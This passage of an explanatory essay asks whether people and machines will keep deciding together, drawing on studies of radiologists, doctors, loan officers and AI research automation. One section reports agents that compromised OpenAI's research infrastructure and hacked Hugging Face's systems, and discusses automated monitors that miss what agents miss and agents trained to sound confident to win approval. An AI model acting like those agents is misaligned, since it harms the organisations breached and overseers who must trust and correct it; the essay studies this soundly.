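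Anthropic argues that machines could speed up AI research a great deal even if they never acquired good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would then spend their time choosing directions for far more work than before. This is plausible, but the partnership would last only as long as those choices need a person. The company also suggests that research judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then learn. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is weak evidence for that, since it comes from moments selected because the human had chosen badly.

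### After the July incident

An agent can complete its task and still do something nobody authorised. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had also hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its agents trained, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra model further, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but increases for other models offset about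 85 per cent of that drop. People could still halt a particular line of work, but the overall pace of training hardly changed that week.

These events support keeping people in charge of what agents may do, but they are weaker evidence for having people watch every step, because there are too many steps. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

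This is deferral on such a large scale that people see almost nothing. If the monitors tend to miss the same things as the agents, just as the leading Go programs all missed the same trick, people will never see the cases where they are most needed.

### Whether people can keep checking

The people who supervise agents may also get worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called deskilling an irony of automation because it leaves operators least ready when the system fails.

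The person supervising an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. After granting many of the agent's requests for permission, she stops reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the agents learn to sound confident.

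This is a position paper, and its evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation, laboratory studies and developers' accounts of their own work. Nobody has yet followed a group of engineers for a year and measured whether they became worse at finding an agent's mistakes. He and colleagues found an increase in silent approvals. Reviewers may have been losing concentration, but they may also have been too busy, or the code may have needed fewer comments.

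Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine user only has to evaluate a page, while someone supervising an agent has to follow a long series of actions as it happens, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second point is stronger, because experience with last year's agent may teach a reviewer to look for mistakes that this year's agent no longer makes.

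Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, planting known errors in the agent's work, rotating staff, and having people regularly work without AI. Planted errors seem especially useful because they would supply the missing measurement. But most of these remedies take human time, which is already the bottleneck. In the earlier example, adding half an hour of safeguards to each two-hour review would lower the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 4. A company under pressure to ship will be tempted to drop the safeguards, unless it reviews fewer changes and reviews those properly.

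### Improving a result and authorising it

An engineer who finds a bug improves the result, and so does a researcher who tells an agent to abandon a dead end. These contributions can shrink to nothing as machines improve.

A manager who decides whether a model may be released authorises the result, and she may do so without changing a line of code. OpenAI reports that its people still set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Better predictions by a machine would not by themselves end that role, as with the loan officer who hears appeals. Authorising need not slow the work down much, because a person who cannot review 1,000 changes a day can still decide once a week whether to release them together.

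To authorise something responsibly, a person has to be able to refuse it for a good reason. If agents write the code, other agents review it and a third group summarises the reviews, that person's reasons for refusing come almost entirely from machines. They could insist on independent evidence, such as a sample of changes that engineers examine without AI help, but this requires enough engineers who can still do that. Improving results and authorising them are therefore harder to separate in practice than in principle, because a company that stops employing people to improve results gradually loses the knowledge that the people authorising them need.

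OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It would further reduce the human contribution to results, including in choosing the questions, where OpenAI and Anthropic both report that people still contribute most.

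## What evidence would tell the two answers apart, and by when

AI companies publish how much of their work machines now do, but those figures do not show how much the remaining human work improves the result. To find out whether joint deciding will last, researchers would have to measure a person's contribution again each time a better machine arrives. If joint deciding is going to last, that contribution will shrink for a while and then level off, but if it is only a transition, the contribution will keep shrinking until it is no longer worth having.

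### What each answer predicts

Researchers could track four things in any field with good records.

| What to measure with each new machine | If people and machines keep deciding together | If the partnership is a passing phase |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the human judgement | Levels off above zero | Falls to about zero |
| Share of cases best left to a person | Levels off | Keeps shrinking |
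| Overrides | Keep correcting more errors than they cause | Come to cause more errors than they correct |
| Unusual cases | People keep their advantage | Machines catch up here too, but later |

All four need data on outcomes, because current practice is a poor guide to which division of work between people and machines would give the best decisions. A hospital may send every scan to a radiologist because the law requires it, and a bank may send no applications to its officers because their time is expensive. Override rates are also ambiguous, because a falling rate may mean that people have learned when to trust the machine or that they have stopped checking it.

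Researchers also have to define unusual cases before they know who was right. Otherwise they will be tempted to call a case unusual because the person beat the machine on it. A bank, for example, could define unusual cases as applicants whose trade hardly appears in the model's training data.

Comparing fields would help too. If hybrids stop helping sooner when the person and the algorithm use the same information, as in the model by Amin and colleagues, that should happen earlier with mammograms, where both examine the same image, than with loans, where the officer also talks to the applicant.

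These measurements could show that a hybrid has stopped helping, but not that one will keep helping indefinitely. Suppose the best weight to give the judgments of a bank's officers is 6 per cent with one model and 5 per cent with each of the next two. The weight seems to have levelled off, but a fourth model that can telephone employers might reduce it to zero.

### Testing whether the person knows more

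Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for private information that works even when the person is less accurate than the machine. Suppose two patients look identical on every fact that an algorithm uses. The algorithm has to treat them alike. If a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home, she is either guessing or using something that the algorithm lacks. The test has five steps:

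1. Collect past cases, with the algorithm's inputs, the person's judgement and the outcome of each.
2. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
3. Count the person's errors.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements, so that each patient gets the decision the doctor made about the other. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

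If the doctor knew nothing beyond the inputs, swapping her decisions would help as often as it hurt. If her real decisions beat nearly all the shuffled versions, she knew something more.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days after being sent home.

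On accuracy alone, a simple scoring rule looked able to replace the doctors. The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients, although only about 42 per cent of all patients turned out to need admission, and their decisions were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time. It would have identified 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent.

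The swaps, by contrast, suggested that the decisions drew on extra information. Swapping left the number of errors unchanged in most of the 1,808 pairs, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 70 pairs, it raised the number of errors 66 times and lowered it 4 times, whereas guessing would have produced a split of about 35 to 35. Without extra information, the chance of such a split was below 1 in 1,000. Some pairs were not exact matches, but among 1,000 pairs that were, the split was 42 to 2.

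So the doctors were using relevant information that the score did not contain. They may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score. But a hospital could record this and add it to the algorithm. Researchers would then have to rerun the test, pairing patients on the longer list of facts. A person who passes the test has relevant information that one particular set of inputs lacks, but she might lose that advantage once someone recorded what she knows. Repeating the test whenever a machine gains new inputs would show whether people's private information is running out.

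The emergency-room result has other limits. The score sorts blood values into bands, so doctors who saw the exact values had more information than the score used, though Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs. Admission can also help produce the outcome, because only a patient in hospital can receive urgent treatment there. The researchers argue that this matters less because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on treatment, and because they counted patients who came back, but this only reduces the problem.

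### Knowing more and deciding better

No two X-rays are identical, so researchers cannot pair them in this way. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead grouped images that a set of algorithms could not tell apart. They used eight leading algorithms to look for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. All eight classified 148 of the images (29.6 per cent) as showing a collapse. Three radiologists, who saw only the same images, could still partly distinguish patients with a collapsed lung from those without among these 148.

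The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist had overruled the algorithms whenever she disagreed.

| Radiologist | Healthy patients correctly cleared | Sick patients wrongly cleared | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

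Letting the radiologists overrule the algorithms would have gained almost nothing, but their opinions were still useful as evidence. When the first radiologist cleared a patient in this group, the chance of a collapsed lung fell from 72 to 49 per cent, which could be a good reason to order another scan.

Better software may also learn to detect what these radiologists saw, since all of it was in the image. Alur and colleagues accept that a richer class of models could make the human judgement unnecessary. In another of their examples, people looked at photographs of teams and guessed which had solved a puzzle. The best-performing group was right 67.3 per cent of the time and an algorithm 72.2 per cent, yet the people's guesses still contained information that the algorithm's predictions lacked. But the algorithm had only 33 recorded features of each photograph, such as the number of people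 in it, whereas a newer model could analyse the photograph itself.

### The same tasks with better machines

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closest to measuring how hybrids change as machines improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models of very different ability. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. For the tasks that mainly required analysis and writing, they also graded what the models produced alone.

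| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

There was synergy with the weaker models, but people using the strongest did worse than the model would have done alone. The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, while the grades of the people using them did not rise. This is what we would expect if hybrids are a passing phase. It is stronger evidence than the review of 106 experiments could provide, because here the models changed while the tasks stayed the same.

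The tasks were self-contained and took about 26 minutes on average, so participants had little chance to use private information. Most came from an online research platform, although they had passed a strict screening. Merali concludes that people actively made the strongest models' work worse, but average grades cannot show how. Participants may have spoiled good drafts, asked the models poor questions or used only part of the answers. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so they had reason to do better. The experiment also had no fixed rule for combining their work with the models', so participants may still have had something to add but not known how.

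### The missing trial

A trial could tell the two answers apart by comparing four ways of deciding the same cases: a person alone, a machine alone, a person who sees the machine's advice but is free to ignore it, and a formula that combines the separate judgements of person and machine. In a bank, one officer would record her estimate without seeing the model's, and the bank would combine the two using weights it had set on earlier cases. A second officer would see the model's estimate before making her own decision.

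The trial needs both kinds of combination. If the free combination does worse than the machine alone while the formula does better, the bank is making poor use of what people can still contribute, as supporters of a lasting partnership suspect. If the formula does no better than the machine either, training officers to use the machine better is unlikely to help. The officer might still improve the decision by supplying facts, so the trial should also test giving the machine the information that only she has.

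The fixed rule can also limit a person's choices instead of taking an average. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. An AI agent scored every possible move, a program removed those that fell more than a set margin below the best score, and the player chose among the rest. With a margin of zero the machine decides alone, and with a wide enough margin the player can make any move. At well-chosen margins, players scored about 30 per cent higher than people without help and over 2 per cent higher than the agent alone, although the agent was much better than unaided players.

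This is only one game and one agent, but the margin would be useful to track. Researchers could repeat the game with better agents and see whether the best margin shrinks to zero.

The trial has to use live cases, because experiments on old files usually leave out what the expert could have learned by making a telephone call. But only one of the four decisions can take effect in a live case, so the bank would have to pick one at random. It would have to grant some loans even when other decisions were to refuse them, or it would never learn whether those applicants would have repaid. It would then have to repeat the trial with each new model and the officers working at the time. Nobody appears to have published a trial like this.

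### How many cases it would take

Only cases in which the hybrid is right and the machine wrong, or the reverse, help to show which is better. Suppose such cases make up 5 per cent of the total, with the person correcting the machine in 3 per cent and spoiling its answer in 2 per cent. The hybrid then gains one percentage point. The number of cases needed to detect a gain is roughly

7.85 × D / g²

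where D is the share of cases on which the two differ in correctness and g is the gain, both as fractions. The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80 per cent chance of finding the gain at the usual 5 per cent level of significance.

| Hybrid and machine differ on | Gain from the person | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 2 points | about 2,000 |
| 5% of cases | 1 point | about 3,900 |
| 5% of cases | half a point | about 15,700 |
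| 1% of cases | 0.2 points | about 19,600 |

As the machine improves, it leaves fewer errors for a person to correct, so the possible gain from including one shrinks and detecting it takes a larger trial. Correspondence chess is an extreme case, since nearly every game is now drawn. Showing that the person now adds almost nothing is no easier, because ruling out a gain of half a point also takes about 15,700 cases. To show that the gain was one point with one machine but only half a point with a later one, researchers would need about 31,000 separate cases with each. Most experiments on hybrids have been far smaller.

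Concentrating on unusual cases would help. If the two differ on 40 per cent of them and the person gains 20 points, about 80 such cases are enough. If only 2 in 100 applications are unusual, a bank would have to sort through about 4,000 to find 80, but its officers would need to judge only those 80. The result would apply only to unusual cases, but those are where a lasting human role is most likely.

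### People change as well

A hybrid may stop helping because the machine has improved or because the person has got worse. Both could happen at once, since the Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after their hospitals introduced it. Researchers could separate the causes by choosing some experts at random to keep practising without the machine. Suppose the gain from a hybrid falls from one point to zero after an upgrade, but only to 0.6 points for the experts who kept practising. Better software then accounts for 0.4 points of the loss and deskilling for 0.6. A hospital could recover the 0.6 points by giving its doctors more practice, if it thought that worthwhile.

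People can also improve. The unaided raters that Jain and colleagues tested improved between rounds, so comparing a new machine with the earlier raters would have overstated its lead by 7.6 points. Comparing new machines with the superforecasters' 2024 predictions on ForecastBench raises a similar problem. Each round of a trial therefore needs fresh judgements from current experts. The researchers also have to decide what "alone" means for a professional who already does her research with AI.

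The outcome also depends on how developers build their models. Rewording a model's instructions did so little to make its errors differ from people's that Byun and Wilder suggest developers may have to intervene during training. If a company trained a model to be right where people tend to be wrong, a hybrid could help again in a field where it had stopped helping.

### Synergy as a track record

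The philosophy paper *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, January 2026) argues for treating past synergy, which it calls complementarity, as evidence that a particular way of working together is reliable, rather than making synergy the standard that every hybrid has to meet. A patient usually cannot check a diagnosis herself, but she has a better reason to accept it if her doctor and the software have a record of correcting each other's mistakes.

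The argument rests on computational reliabilism, which holds that someone is justified in accepting the output of a process if that process usually gives good results. A record of synergy is one sign of reliability, alongside proper validation, trained users and close monitoring of updates, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A doctor who always followed software that never made a mistake would be perfectly reliable without synergy, because nobody could improve on the software. Two poor judges can do better together than either does alone and still be wrong most of the time. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement.

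They also want anyone who claims synergy to count its cost. Their measure is

net gain = (errors of the better party alone − errors of the pair) − λ × cost

where λ is the smallest improvement that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. Suppose a model alone gets 50 of 1,000 loan applications wrong and the model with an officer gets 45 wrong. If she spends five minutes on each application, the bank pays for about 83 hours of work to avoid five errors, or nearly 17 hours for each. A bank that is willing to spend at most ten hours on avoiding an error should not bother, although the synergy is real.

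A track record is a sensible way to judge whether to rely on a hybrid now, but it is less help in predicting how long the hybrid will last, because it covers only one version of the software and one group of users. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how well synergy lasts when the machine is updated or the people learn. A hospital that replaces its software every year, for example, will never have more than a year's record for the version it is using.

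### How soon the evidence could arrive

Weather services could have an answer first. They can check a forecast within days, and could compare each official forecast with the one a program would have issued from the same guidance. If they started in 2027, a year might be enough to judge everyday forecasts, but hurricanes are too rare to judge in that time. A software company could skip human review for a random sample of low-risk changes and count ordinary faults within months, but it might not discover a security hole for years.

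According to Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on unusual conditional questions about politics and economics should have results within a few months. These will show whether people still forecast such questions better than AI, but not whether forecasters and AI do better together.

Trials in medicine and the courts take much longer. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in 2026. Dane County began its bail trial in 2017, and the final report came out in 2024. At the same pace, a mammography trial that started in 2027 would report in about 2032, and a bail trial in about 2034. By then, hospitals and courts might have replaced the software they tested several times.

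A permanent trial would reduce this delay. A bank that handles 2,000 applications a week could put a random 100 of them through all four ways of deciding. In 39 weeks it would collect enough cases to detect a one-point gain, but it would then have to wait for the borrowers to repay or default. Detecting a half-point gain would take about three years of applications, and the bank would probably have changed its model by then.

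### Why forecasts of general AI do not answer the question

People often turn to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. These forecasts differ by decades. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Under the survey's demanding definition, the AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

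The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives separate dates for different milestones and has changed them a lot. In its best-known scenario, published in April 2025, AI programs with full autonomy in 2027. Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) reported in January that Kokotajlo had moved superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to 2034. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that he and his co-authors now expected autonomous programming in the early 2030s.

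By November the project had moved its dates forward again. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, which implies that the project thought it at least as likely as not.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, because a machine could take over AI research before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants. But the two groups also disagree about the speed of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

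By contrast, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real work than in benchmarks. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the well-known extrapolations implied. Todd and Naam could both be right if machines are passing tests sooner than forecasters expected while real work remains harder than the tests.

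Neither set of dates forecasts when hybrids will end in a particular field. The survey's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the one that is hardest to automate, and people may stop improving a machine's reading of mammograms decades earlier. Hybrids could also outlast AGI, since a weaker judge can still improve a stronger one and the law can still require a human signature. Automating AI research would probably produce better machines sooner, but it would not by itself give them people's private information.
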